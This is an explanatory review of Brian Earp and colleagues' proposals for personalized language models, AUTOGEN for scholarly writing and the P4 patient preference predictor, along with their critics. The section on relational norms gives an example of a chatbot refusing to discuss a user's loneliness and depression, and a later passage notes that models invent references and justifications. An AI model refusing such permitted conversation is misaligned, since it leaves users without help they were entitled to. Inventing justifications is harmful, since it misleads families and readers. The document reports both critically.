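# Brian D. Earp and co-authors on personalized language models in medicine and scholarship, and their critics

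## Background: the authors, the technique and the shared idea

A personalized language model is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adapted to text by or about one person or a small group. Since 2023 the bioethicist Brian D. Earp and a changing circle of co-authors have argued that such models could extend a person's work and choices beyond what the person could manage alone. They began with scholarship, training models called AUTOGEN on their own academic papers to help draft new ones. In 2024 they turned to medicine and proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, which would estimate which treatment a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen. Both proposals drew criticism, including from people who have also written with the group.

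### The authors

According to Earp's website, Earp is associate professor of biomedical ethics at the National University of Singapore (NUS), with courtesy appointments in philosophy and psychology, and directs the Oxford-NUS Centre for Neuroethics and Society. Earp received a joint doctorate in philosophy and psychology from Yale in 2021, and the group's work reflects both fields, since it tends to follow an ethical argument with a survey of public opinion. Earp is also co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which published part of the dispute over the P4, and has a book, *Me, Myself, & AI*, under contract with MIT Press.

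This work has several recurring authors besides Earp. Sebastian Porsdam Mann works on law and bioscience at the University of Copenhagen and also holds a post in Singapore. He is first author of the 2023 AUTOGEN paper and shares first authorship with Earp on *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), which has more than sixty authors. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher at Singapore and Oxford who wrote a 2020 book on "love drugs" with Earp, appears on most of the papers. Cristina Voinea at Oxford and Jemima Allen at Monash University in Melbourne are also recurring co-authors.

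Annette Rid and David Wendler, bioethicists at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health, proposed the original Patient Preference Predictor (PPP) in 2014. This statistical tool would guess a patient's wishes from the survey answers of demographically similar people. Critics objected that other people's answers are the wrong basis for a decision about an individual patient. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues introduced the P4 to meet that objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Rid and Wendler are among the paper's twelve authors.

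The group and its critics also overlap. In 2023, the philosopher Sven Nyholm co-wrote a paper with Porsdam Mann and Earp on credit and blame for AI-generated text. Later that year he wrote a sceptical commentary on AUTOGEN, and he subsequently co-wrote *Relational Norms*.

### How the technique works

A language model estimates what comes next in a text. The software first splits the existing text into tokens. *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) describes a token as "a short word or a fragment of a word". A neural network then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. A page of prose takes several hundred of these picks.

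Each probability depends on the text so far and the network's weights, written as p(next token | text so far, weights). The weights are numbers inside the network, and GPT-3, the model underlying the first AUTOGENs, has 175 billion of them. During training, the network predicts each token of a passage in turn, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. (Formally, it lowers the sum of −log p over all the tokens in the training text.) After training on enough text, the weights encode grammar, many facts, common styles of argument and a fair amount of prejudice.

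Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialized set of texts. To imitate a scholar, a developer might supply the titles and abstracts of that scholar's papers, each followed by the introduction the scholar actually wrote. Training on these examples adjusts the model's weights again, making it more likely to produce that scholar's phrasing and habits of argument, even when the prompt contains no sample of them. The P4 paper describes fine-tuning as exposing only "the last few layers" of the network to the new text, but engineers can also update every weight, or train a small add-on and leave the rest alone. They can also choose how many times the model passes over each kind of material. Earp and colleagues suggest more passes over health questionnaires and medical records than over a patient's shopping history. However, a model that sees a small set of texts too often starts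 to reproduce them by rote.

Few-shot prompting changes the text given to the model and leaves its weights alone. A user might paste in three treatment questions with the answers a patient once gave, then add a fourth question with no answer. The continuation that best fits the pattern is an answer in that patient's manner. Without the examples, the model is generic again. Few-shot prompting is quick and needs no technical skill, whereas fine-tuning takes more text and computing and produces new weights that may contain private information. In a related method, retrieval, a program searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt.

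The group defines a personalized model as any model that someone has adapted to text by or about particular people. The definition appears in a footnote to *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, a 2024 reply to critics. It covers all of these methods, but in the early papers the term mostly refers to fine-tuned models.

The same reply concedes that personalization is "a matter of degree", which affects everything the group proposes. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode an enormous amount of other people's writing. A philosopher's hundred published papers can change those weights a lot, while a few dozen emails may hardly change them. Where the personal text offers no guidance, the model produces whatever its general training makes likely, biases included, in the same confident prose, so a reader can't easily tell which parts reflect the person. The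 group thought the personalization in its own AUTOGEN models was "significant", but that was an informal judgment about published academics, who are close to a best case, whereas most patients have written very little about ventilators or feeding tubes.

### The shared idea

The papers seem to share the idea that a model built from a person's own words can extend what that person does or would choose. This is an interpretation of the group's work as a whole, and its closest statements of the idea each concern a particular use. The P4 paper describes a "digital psychological twin" that others could question during a medical crisis about the patient's likely wishes. Two years later, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the debate, described an "AI simulation of the patient that would encode their unique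 preferences and values". The boldest wording is in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2024), which considers whether a digital copy could offer "a kind of person extension" as an alternative to prolonging biological life.

Earp was more guarded in an interview about the P4 with the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck. Earp attributed the demand for individual data to people making decisions for a patient, who "may feel" that they should go by that patient's own beliefs and values. Speaking for the group, Earp called the P4 "still mostly theoretical" and said that a prototype was under way.

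The extension and twin metaphors are not quite consistent, since an extension belongs to the person, as a prosthetic hand does, while a twin is somebody else. Which of the two a model resembles seems to depend a lot on whether the person is able to correct it. A scholar can read a draft, delete a paragraph and take responsibility for the rest, and the group insists on this process, which it calls co-creation. A patient in a vegetative state cannot correct the model, so relatives and doctors would have to check it, though they would be consulting it because they were unsure what the patient wanted. So even if the P4 can use the same software as AUTOGEN, the ethical case for AUTOGEN does not simply carry over to it.

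The technical case for AUTOGEN does not automatically carry over to the P4 either. Earp and colleagues offer AUTOGEN as a precedent, but they acknowledge that the early experiments concerned people's styles of writing and argument, not their medical preferences. A model could reproduce someone's prose style accurately and still wrongly predict whether they would accept dialysis.

The phrase "own words" is also somewhat too narrow. The definition includes text that only describes a person, and a P4 might learn from a doctor's records or from answers that relatives give after the patient has lost capacity. The further the material gets from the patient's own statements, the more the model depends on other people's impressions, which it was supposed to improve on.

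### Related proposals

Earp and the same collaborators have suggested several other uses of language models. Some of these rely on personal data and some do not.

The proposal closest to the shared idea is a tool for self-knowledge. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose iSAGE, a model fine-tuned on a user's reflections, messages and past choices. It would infer the values behind those choices and use them to give moral advice. If someone who values family highly took a job with constant travel, for example, iSAGE could use her calendar and email to point out that her visits home were becoming less frequent. The user is present and can reject the inference, and the authors think even a rejection would prompt useful reflection. They call the contribution "theoretical only", and they worry that an unflattering description of users might lead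 them to give up on an ideal or might become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Generative systems that imitate a particular person have been called twins, doppelgängers and duplicates. To standardize the terminology, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp proposed "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind", or AI SIM, in "Digital Twins or AI SIMs?". Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen built on this in "From AI SIM to AI Twinning" with a spectrum that runs from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. In "Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people" (2026), Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, with Earp as last author, claim only that such models can reproduce "aspects or signs" of someone's psychology.

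Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) later extended these simulations to forecasting. In *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, they imagine a person who, before making a life-changing decision, simulates how their own life might unfold under each option. They leave open whether anyone can build such a simulation, since it would have to model the person's surroundings and how the decision might change the person's values.

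Consent-GPT shares authors and a hospital setting with the P4, but it is not personalized. Before an operation, surgeons commonly leave part of the consent conversation to junior doctors, who often lack the time or knowledge to do it well. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) ask whether a chatbot could ethically take over some of that conversation. The chatbot would need to know about the procedure, its risks and the clinical guidelines, as the follow-up study *Is Consent-GPT valid?* sets out, but it would not need a model of the patient's mind.

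Research ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, must approve studies on human subjects. Researchers complain of delays and say that different committees reach different verdicts on similar studies. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose fine-tuning a model on the ethics literature and a committee's past decisions and minutes, adding retrieval of current rules, and using the model to screen applications before the human members decide. The paper calls this proposal "application-specific" and reserves "personalized" for models based on material by or about a specific individual, though one could stretch that term to cover a committee, since it is a group of people.

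*Relational Norms* departs furthest from the shared idea, because it treats the AI as the other party in a relationship. Earp and colleagues observe that people expect different things of a friend, a boss and a nurse, and they ask which of those expectations should apply when a chatbot fills the role. In their example, a user confesses to being lonely and depressed, and the chatbot declines to discuss it. That may be a sensible boundary for a mathematics tutor, but it looks like a serious fault in an app that screens for mental health problems. They also point out that the company providing the AI shapes the interaction between the AI and the user, which would also be true of a personalized model that runs on a company's servers.

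## 2023 to 2026: models trained on a scholar's own papers

### The AUTOGEN experiment

In 2023 Porsdam Mann, Earp, Savulescu and two co-authors made four AUTOGENs, short for "AI Unique Tailored Output GENerators", from GPT-3. They trained three of the models on one author's papers each, and the fourth on the papers of all three. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu (2023), in an article for the National University of Singapore's medical school, explain that they used only their first-author papers because they had largely written those themselves. They add that nothing stops others from training a model on any articles they like, including someone else's.

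Earp and his co-authors then had the models draft introductions from the titles and abstracts of real and hypothetical papers. Quality varied more than it did with the base GPT-3 model, but many drafts beat the base model's in format, style, overall quality and the novelty of their ideas. The co-authors thought the models were more useful for prose than for ideas. *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, their 2024 reply to critics, says more flatly that the AUTOGENs had "outperformed" GPT-3. The earlier wording is more informative because a model with uneven output suits someone who will choose among several drafts but is risky for someone who will use the first.

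The evaluation was informal. The authors know their own voices best, but they were judging their own invention. Base GPT-3 was also a weak baseline because it lacked the instruction-following training of later chat models. Some of the improvement may have come from learning what an academic introduction looks like rather than how Earp or Savulescu argues. A model fine-tuned on another bioethicist's papers would have been a useful comparison.

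The group later repeated the fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 and saw no large difference in performance. The newer models did keep to the right format more reliably and handle prompts other than a title and abstract better. They also wrote more coherently at length, where the first AUTOGENs had tended to trail off. The group had an AUTOGEN write the last sentence of the 2024 reply, which recommended that academics "engage in co-creation to ensure that the technology is used responsibly". The sentence is fluent and on topic, but any chatbot might have written it without this fine-tuning.

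### Old ideas, blind spots and missing authors

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the AUTOGEN paper with a set of commentaries, and the group answered most of the critical ones by appealing to co-creation. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu describe the human in this process as a "discriminating senior co-author or editor" who checks the model's output for accuracy and fit and revises it over several rounds, so just pasting in the output does not count as co-creation.

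David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini worried about the quality of what scholars would publish. An AUTOGEN does best on subjects close to its training papers and has trouble making insightful connections between concepts, so its easiest use is to repackage what its owner has already said. The group replied that the two critics had aimed most of their objections at "widespread and indiscriminate use" and had accepted some uses, such as writing lecture notes. The group considered any kind of writing acceptable if the author keeps to normal standards. This works well for factual errors, which a careful editor can find and correct, but less well for stale ideas, because an editor who replaces a stale idea with a fresh one has done the hard part of the paper without the model.

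Resnik and Hosseini, like Sebastian Laacke and Charlotte Gauckler, also worried that a model trained on a scholar's papers will copy the scholar's prejudices and fallacies along with the style. The group agreed, but said that people who write by hand have the same problem, and suggested asking a language model to look for such faults. That could help if a different model does the checking. Co-creation alone offers little protection, because the scholar checking the draft has the same blind spots as when writing the papers. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, later called the reinforcement of a person's existing biases "a real concern about personalization".

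Laacke and Gauckler also objected more broadly that ethics consists of reflection and debate, including attention to the people a decision affects, and that language models can't do this. In its reply, the group cited studies in which models wrote consensus statements that integrated different viewpoints, and text that readers found at least as empathic as human writing. It also included a summary of the two critics' commentary, and then revealed that Anthropic's Claude 2 had written that paragraph. This showed that a model can summarize a philosophical argument, but not that anyone had reflected on the argument. Under co-creation, the human still has to do that reflection.

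In *Meaning by Courtesy*, Ostertag questions whether the drafts mean anything. Readers normally assume that a writer intended to communicate something, believed it and tried to make it consistent. No one had such intentions when an AUTOGEN produced its text, so any coherence or novelty is "in the eye of the beholder". Ostertag concludes that readers will extend their usual good faith to generated papers and miss falsehoods and contradictions.

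The group gave three replies. The first was that a text can have a meaning apart from its writer's intentions, as when courts interpret a treaty by the ordinary sense of its terms and by how states have since applied it. The second was that language models learn from sentences that people did mean. The third, to which the group gave the most weight, was that an editor who vets and approves a draft supplies the missing intention, even without changing a word.

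The third reply seems right about meaning, because a minister who reads out a speechwriter's text means what it says. But the reply doesn't resolve most of Ostertag's practical worry, because a reader can't tell whether somebody scrutinized a draft and left it unchanged or barely read it.

### More papers, fewer ideas

Even careful authors could collectively do harm if they all produced more papers. In *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish*, Erler (2023) expects scholars under pressure to publish to write more barely publishable papers. Journals would need more reviewers, and reviewers might use AI to avoid reading submissions in full. Erler thinks a ban would fail because existing tools can't reliably detect generated text. Erler instead proposes that editors and hiring committees insist on quality and set standards that nobody can meet by submitting a model's output more or less unchanged.

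Erler is more worried about uniform thinking than about uniform prose. A few companies supply most of the models, so researchers who ask similar questions will get similar suggestions. If AI raises the number of papers scholars are expected to publish, they will have less time to develop their own ideas and more reason to ask a model for inspiration, which raises output again. Personalization may not help much, because a model needs other people's writing to be useful for generating ideas, and Erler thinks a person's reasoning is much harder to copy than their style.

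*Citing Less Critically* (2026) offers some support for this worry. It found that six language models produced too few contrasting citations, those that set a paper against earlier work. The evidence comes from computer science papers and does not isolate personalized models.

The group accepted that AUTOGENs would probably raise expectations and intensify competition. It suggested that scholars could produce the same amount in less time and perhaps move to a four-day week, but this is hard to reconcile with its prediction that expectations would rise. It argued more convincingly that only a radical change in how institutions fund and evaluate research would solve the problem.

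Hazem Zohny was much more optimistic. In the AUTOGEN paper, Earp and co-authors had worried that established scholars would benefit most because they had more papers to train a model on. Zohny replied that junior scholars could fine-tune models on senior colleagues' papers, since copyright does not protect a writing style. Zohny also thought that more uniform prose might be an improvement, because many academics write obscurely. The group was most interested in Zohny's suggestion that people could use personalized models to read papers as well as to write them. They tried this on Zohny's commentary, asking a model for flash cards, a slide presentation and a one-sentence version for a five-year-old.

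### Whose work is it?

Nyholm asked what would follow if an AUTOGEN worked perfectly. He thought its output would be more like the work of a "digital twin coauthor" than an enhancement of the researcher's own work. When other philosophers write in the style of Saul Kripke, nobody thinks they have enhanced Kripke's work. Nyholm also imagined a scholar who becomes too impaired to write and secretly relies on an AUTOGEN for everything. If other people kept using the model after the scholar's death, its papers would hardly count as enhancements of the scholar's work, and Nyholm could not see why the papers it produced during the scholar's life should count either. John McMillan, another commentator, was more willing to credit the original author. He suggested that if Jorge Luis Borges had trained a model and wanted it to continue after his death, the causal connection between Borges and the new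 stories might be strong enough to make them Borges's own.

The group answered that scholars should receive credit "in proportion to the quality and degree of co-creation involved". This mostly replaces the question of credit with the question of how much the human did. A scholar who does little deserves little credit under this rule, which is also Nyholm's view. If the scholar does a lot, the credit is for the present work of choosing, rewriting and checking, which would presumably earn as much if the draft came from an ordinary chatbot. Neither case shows that a scholar deserves credit because the model learned from that scholar's papers.

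The group argues separately that it would be wrong for the group to claim authorship of text from a model trained on Nyholm's papers, but less problematic for Nyholm to do so. It also notes that nobody is cheated, because an AUTOGEN has no interest in recognition, unlike a junior researcher whose professor takes the credit. But that does not show that the user earned anything, and rival scholars might still have a complaint. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu themselves call academia "a human battleground" over positions, funding and accolades. Past effort is also an awkward basis for new credit, since the scholar has already received credit for the earlier papers.

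For reasons of fairness and inclusion, the group would exempt scholars with impairments from the proportional rule, letting them claim credit even if the model did most of the work. The group draws on a sympathetic commentary by Sumeeta Varma, who argued, partly from personal experience, that language models could open academic careers to people who would otherwise face insurmountable barriers. Varma also warned that some impairments prevent people from using the models at all, and that overreliance could erode the skills that make the models useful. The group added that someone with few publications could start with a model trained on an adviser's papers, with permission, and add their own writing over time. The argument for inclusion is appealing, but it concerns who should be able to take part in academic life, so Nyholm could accept it and still say that the model wrote the paper.

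### Credit and blame

The group's view of credit goes back to *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, a 2023 paper by Porsdam Mann, Earp, Nyholm and colleagues. The paper argued that a person must show effort or talent, or make some sacrifice, to deserve credit for a good result, but need only be reckless or negligent to deserve blame for a bad one. Language models reduce the effort and skill behind a text but don't excuse carelessness. So a student who hands in a chatbot's essay deserves little praise if it is good, while someone who publishes a chatbot's false medical advice without checking it deserves the usual blame. The paper predicted "achievement gaps", in which useful work gets done but no human can claim it as an achievement.

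Personalization might narrow the gap if past effort counts. Earp and colleagues tested whether the public thinks it does in an experiment with 1,802 people in four countries between July and September 2023. Each participant read one version of a story about Robin, who quickly skims a blog post and then publishes it. Robin had written the post by hand, with a standard model such as ChatGPT, or with a model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either helpful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

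The table shows how much the average rating changed when Robin used a personalized model instead of a standard one. Cohen's *d*, in brackets, expresses each change in standard deviations.

| Country | Participants | Change in credit for a helpful post | Change in blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | +14.3 (0.58) | +1.8 (0.11) |
| United States | 463 | +17.6 (0.68) | −2.7 (−0.16) |
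| China | 603 | +5.1 (0.26), not significant | +5.3 (0.34) |
| Singapore | 288 | +17.6 (0.68) | +3.7 (0.18) |

Personalization raised credit by a moderate amount everywhere except China. It did not significantly affect blame outside China, and the difference in China was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology. Blame was higher than credit in every condition, as the asymmetry predicts, although Earp and colleagues caution that the two ratings used different scales. Contrary to the theory, British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either kind of model than for writing the harmful post by hand.

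Robin received 12 to 25 points less credit for using a standard model than for writing by hand. With a personalized model, Robin's credit was "statistically indistinguishable" from that for unaided work. This doesn't establish that the two were equal, since average credit was 4 to 7 points lower with the personalized model in all three countries with a comparison, and the difference in China narrowly missed significance. Singapore had no comparison because a programming error spoiled the condition in which Robin wrote by hand.

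The design also creates a difficulty for the group's own position, because Robin only skims the post in every version, so the extra credit can't be a reward for careful co-creation. Some participants said they were crediting the earlier writing. "It's Robin's own work that the LLM [is] based on," one Singaporean woman said. So the public seems to accept the argument from past effort that Nyholm resists, and to apply it even when the user has done almost nothing to the draft. This is useful for setting policy, but a survey can't determine whether the participants were right.

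In two British studies with 774 participants, *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* compared reactions to identical paintings with different descriptions of how the artist had made them. Participants gave an artist more credit for using a personalized image generator than a standard one, but they did not find the paintings more beautiful and were no more willing to call them "true art".

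### Disclosing the model's help

If credit depends on how much the human did, others need a way to find out. In 2023 Porsdam Mann and colleagues wanted publishers to require authors to state whether, how and why they had used a language model, and to include the prompts and resulting text in an appendix. They did this for their own paper, disclosing that ChatGPT had produced a brainstorming document and submitting an appendix. In the 2024 reply, the group identified the Claude paragraph and the AUTOGEN sentence, and said it had written the rest of the main text by hand.

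The group's formal guidelines, published in November 2024, were less demanding. *Guidelines for ethical use and acknowledgement of large language models* (Porsdam Mann, Vazirani and colleagues, 2024) requires authors to check the text and guarantee its accuracy, contribute substantially to the work, and acknowledge the model's help. The paper provides a standard statement that authors can include with a manuscript. CeBIL (2024), the Copenhagen research centre where Porsdam Mann works, explains that a substantial contribution has to go beyond "merely processing AI outputs".

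Porsdam Mann gave reasons for the lighter rule in an interview with the science journalist Kristian Sjøgren for the article *Using artificial intelligence to write scientific articles can be ethical* (2025). He said that a full record of prompts and edits quickly becomes cumbersome, and that researchers would hide their use of the models if such a record were required. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* adds that some researchers would stop using the models, and lose help with finding gaps in an argument or writing in a second language.

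These are reasonable objections to a paperwork requirement, but the change creates a problem for the group's theory of credit. Readers of a one-line acknowledgement learn that a model helped but have little idea how much. Porsdam Mann also told Sjøgren that writing good prompts could be a substantial contribution, which makes it even harder for readers to judge how much work the humans did.

In a 2025 experiment, the Uehiro Oxford Institute, where Earp and Savulescu have both worked, avoided the problem by claiming no credit for the text. OpenAI's o3 model wrote four blog posts on ethical questions in the news for the institute's *Practically Prompted*. The institute published them unedited, with a short, clearly separate human commentary and links to the prompt. Readers could see who had done what, but the posts were not co-created.

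### Ideas without a source

Readers can learn from a disclosure that a model contributed an idea, but not where the model got it. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this gap in *The Provenance Problem* by imagining a researcher who gives a model fragments of an argument, receives a coherent paragraph and asks for light edits. The paragraph closely follows the substance of "Smith (1975)". The researcher hasn't knowingly copied anyone, but Smith gets no credit.

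The technology makes this hard to prevent. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains that a language model keeps no record of which documents lie behind a given passage of its output. Models often invent references when asked for them, and even systems that retrieve real documents can cite them for the wrong claims. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have always used more ideas than they cite, but agrees that disclosure alone won't solve the problem. It recommends new citation standards and a way to credit original framing separately from AI-assisted execution.

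The provenance paper is hard to reconcile with what Porsdam Mann, one of its four authors, told Sjøgren eight months earlier. He said that an idea's origin "is not relevant as long as it advances science", and that for an idea based on argument it was enough to acknowledge the model. He was answering a question about ideas that a model creates. Smith's case shows why that category is hard to apply, since the researcher cannot tell whether the model created the idea or repeated it.

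*Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025), a blog post that does not discuss the provenance paper directly, argues that scholars cite whoever published an idea first, whether or not they got it from that person. On this view, the researcher should have searched the literature and found Smith, just as if the researcher had thought of the idea independently. If Jones had published the same idea first, in 1960, and the model had learned it from Smith, citing Jones would satisfy the rule of priority but leave Smith's influence unrecorded.

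*Provenance Anxiety* (2025) objects that Earp and colleagues fail to distinguish automating a writer's work from augmenting it. It also notes that Earp and colleagues used language models in writing their article, as their acknowledgements disclose. The distinction matters for co-creation because a researcher who develops a paragraph over many rounds has more chances to recognize Smith's argument, but only if they have read Smith. A personalized model could make the problem worse because it would return Smith's argument in the researcher's own style, so the researcher might have less reason to suspect that it came from someone else.

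## 2024 to 2026: predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

### The case of S

Co-creation requires an author who can read a draft and reject it, but the group's medical proposal is for people who have lost that ability. Earp and colleagues begin the 2024 P4 paper with S, a 26-year-old woman who collapses at home in cardiac arrest. Doctors resuscitate her, but a lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue this treatment or withdraw it and let her die. S never wrote an advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have chosen. The details loosely follow the case of Terri Schiavo, whose husband and parents had the same disagreement.

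In many parts of the world, a surrogate deciding for an incapacitated patient has to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have chosen in these circumstances if she were able to, and the claim is that this choice is the right one. A predictor can help only with the factual question, but much of the dispute over the P4 concerns the moral claim.

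Substituted judgment comes second in the usual order for surrogate decisions, which Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Surrogates should first follow any wishes the patient expressed in advance. If there are none, they should use substituted judgment, working out her likely wishes from her values and past choices. They should turn to the best interests standard, doing whatever would benefit her most, only if they know nothing about her values or past choices. S's family has to use substituted judgment, which surrogates often get wrong and often find very distressing.

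Rid and Wendler designed the PPP for such cases. Researchers would survey a large sample of the population, recording characteristics such as age, gender and insurance status, along with the treatment each person would want in hypothetical situations. An algorithm would then use the correlations to predict the wishes of a patient who had never taken the survey. It might find, for example, that most young women with a background like S's would not want tube feeding to continue. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler considered three roles for the prediction. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless a surrogate objects, or a strong default that applies unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

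Stephen John has defended the strictest version of the objection to using other people's answers, which holds that a decision for S should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that she herself considered or would have considered. S may never have regarded her age or her insurance as a reason to refuse a feeding tube. The PPP would also fail her if her views were unusual for someone of her background.

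### How the P4 would work

The P4 would use material about S herself. Earp and colleagues describe five versions, which developers could combine:

- S's own writing, such as emails, blog posts and social media posts, with records of her past treatment decisions and perhaps transcripts of conversations with her doctors.
- Her answers to direct questions about hypothetical treatments, which she might have given at a checkup or while planning her care.
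- Her choices in a series of trade-offs, possibly presented as a game on her phone, which might reveal values that she could not have described.
- Answers from relatives and friends about what she would want, probably collected after she lost capacity.
- Any of this material, added to a base model that developers had already trained on population data, which would combine the P4 with something like the PPP.

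The direct questions and the trade-offs seem the most promising, but both require the patient to have prepared in advance. If S did neither, only her writing, her records and her relatives' answers remain, and her relatives disagree. Sharadin, who had also criticized the PPP, objects that Earp and colleagues do not specify which emails, posts or platforms should count, and that there are several reasonable ways to build a P4. If two versions made different predictions, S's family would have to settle that disagreement too.

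The developer would fine-tune a language model on this material, as the group did for AUTOGEN. Some of the text deserves more weight, and repeating that text is the simplest way to give it more. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a patient whose health questionnaires are a quarter as long as her shopping history.

| Material | Length in tokens | Share of training, one pass over each | Share of training, eight passes over the questionnaires and one over the shopping history |
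|---|---|---|---|
| Health questionnaires | 10,000 | 20% | 67% |
| Shopping history | 40,000 | 80% | 33% |

With eight passes, the questionnaires supply 80,000 of the 120,000 training tokens, so they influence the result much more. Their share of the tokens is only a rough guide to that influence, because a model usually learns less from later passes over the same text than from the first. Repetition also adds emphasis without adding information, so if the questionnaires included no question about feeding tubes, eight passes will not reveal what the patient thought of them.

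Earp and colleagues want the P4 to predict three things: which treatments the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision (including how far to involve her family), and how strong and certain both preferences are. The third could change the advice. If S leaned slightly towards stopping the feeding but cared a great deal that her husband should decide, the best way to follow her wishes might be to leave the choice to him.

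The strength and certainty of a patient's preference are also the easiest parts of a prediction to misread. Because a model's prose doesn't show how good its evidence is, Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 should report how confident it is. They add that this would give a more realistic picture of patients who are unsure. But a prediction of 60% could mean either that S was torn or that she had a firm view and the model had little evidence of it, and a family would need to know which.

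The P4 would advise surrogates, who would keep whatever legal authority they already have. This is more cautious than a 2020 proposal by Hubbard and Greenblum, who argued that an algorithm should replace the family if it was more accurate and less biased. The 2024 paper left open whether a P4 should ever override a surrogate. By 2026, Earp and colleagues wanted hospital policies to ensure that relatives and the medical team remain responsible for the decision.

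### Former autonomy and the placebo case

Using a patient's own data answers the complaint that the patient preference predictor (PPP) relies on data about other people. But some critics think that no machine could respect a patient's autonomy, because it cannot appreciate the reasons behind her preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds surrogates to that standard. If a patient had recently told her husband that she would refuse tube feeding, he could report this without understanding why, and few people would accuse him of disrespecting her autonomy.

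This is a good reply to the objection, but it uses a favourable example. The husband is passing on what S said, whereas a P4's inference about her wishes from emails about other things is a guess. Relatives also guess, and doctors listen to them, so there would still be a double standard. But doctors can ask a relative what the guess is based on.

The group hopes that a P4 could answer that question too. In the group's sample explanation, which Earp and colleagues repeat in the 2026 paper, the P4 cites an email that John, the patient, sent to Jack in 1990. John was sad that Jack's father could not communicate after a stroke, and wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The group calls this a relevant but not decisive reason. It would help John's family, though a simple search of his emails might have found it without any prediction. The family would also have to check that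 the email exists and matches the P4's description, since language models can invent plausible justifications.

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, makes a more basic objection, which would apply even if the P4 were always right. He reconstructs the case for the P4 from these premises: (1) substituted judgment is a way to respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy; (2) respecting her autonomy means choosing what she would choose; (3) choosing what she would choose requires knowing her treatment preferences; and (4) the P4 can identify those preferences. Annoni rejects the first two.

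Annoni's main example is a doctor who secretly gives a competent patient a placebo. The doctor has good reason to think the patient would prefer this, and the placebo has the effect the patient wants. Annoni argues that the doctor still has not respected the patient's autonomy, so respect must involve more than satisfying preferences. He adds that if matching someone's values were enough for incapacitated patients, it should be enough for competent ones too, and doctors could then justify deceiving them. He thinks autonomy requires explicit, specific consent that the patient has actually given.

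Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that they never held either premise. They had written about a patient's former autonomy, and had described choosing what she would have chosen as one of several ways to respect it. They also think consent takes priority only where a patient can give it. The doctor with the placebo could have asked the patient, but nobody can ask S., so they think her surrogates should look for other expressions of her autonomy, first in any advance directive and then in her general values. They add that much accepted practice would fail Annoni's standard, including emergency treatment of unconscious patients and broad consent to research on stored tissue.

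The reply deals with the placebo case, since the wrong there is the deception and no one is deceiving S. It is less clear that acting on her inferred values counts as respecting her autonomy. Huang and Cong (2025), in *Ethical consideration of the limitation of substitute judgement and AI preference predictors*, cite two reasons to value autonomy that the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock distinguished. People are usually the best judges of their own interests, and making a decision oneself also has worth. A good P4 might serve S's interests as she saw them, but it could not give her any part in the decision. Funer and Hempeler draw on the same philosophers to argue, similarly, that an advance directive is an act of will, while a prediction, however accurate, is only evidence of what someone would have willed.

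The two sides partly agree in practice. In the blog post *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni (2024) calls the P4 promising and says it could honour a patient's unique identity and relieve her surrogates. Earp's group accepts both aims. The two sides still disagree about how much a prediction should count when the family thinks following it would be bad for the patient. If following it respects her autonomy, there is a case for putting it ahead of her best interests, but if doing so only honours her identity or comforts her relatives, the prediction is one consideration among several.

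Ballantyne and Style, in a commentary on the P4, proposed using it to fill in a draft advance directive while the person can still edit and approve it, which would avoid much of this dispute. The group welcomed the idea. It is the medical use closest to co-creation, because the person would turn the prediction into a decision. But it shares a weakness with co-creation, since a person can approve a draft without thinking about it. Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, raises a similar worry about the P4 in general. He argues that contemplating death helps people work out which of their preferences matter most, and that patients and surrogates may leave this to the AI.

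### Her choice or her values?

Schwan, another commentator, asked what a P4 should predict. It could aim for the choice the patient would actually make, or the one that best fits her values and commitments. In the 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues choose the second. They do not want a P4 to reproduce irrational fears, weakness of will or passing moods. In their example, a patient had a morbid fear of needles that kept him from consenting to intravenous drugs when he was competent. They think this alone is no reason to withhold the drugs once he has lost capacity.

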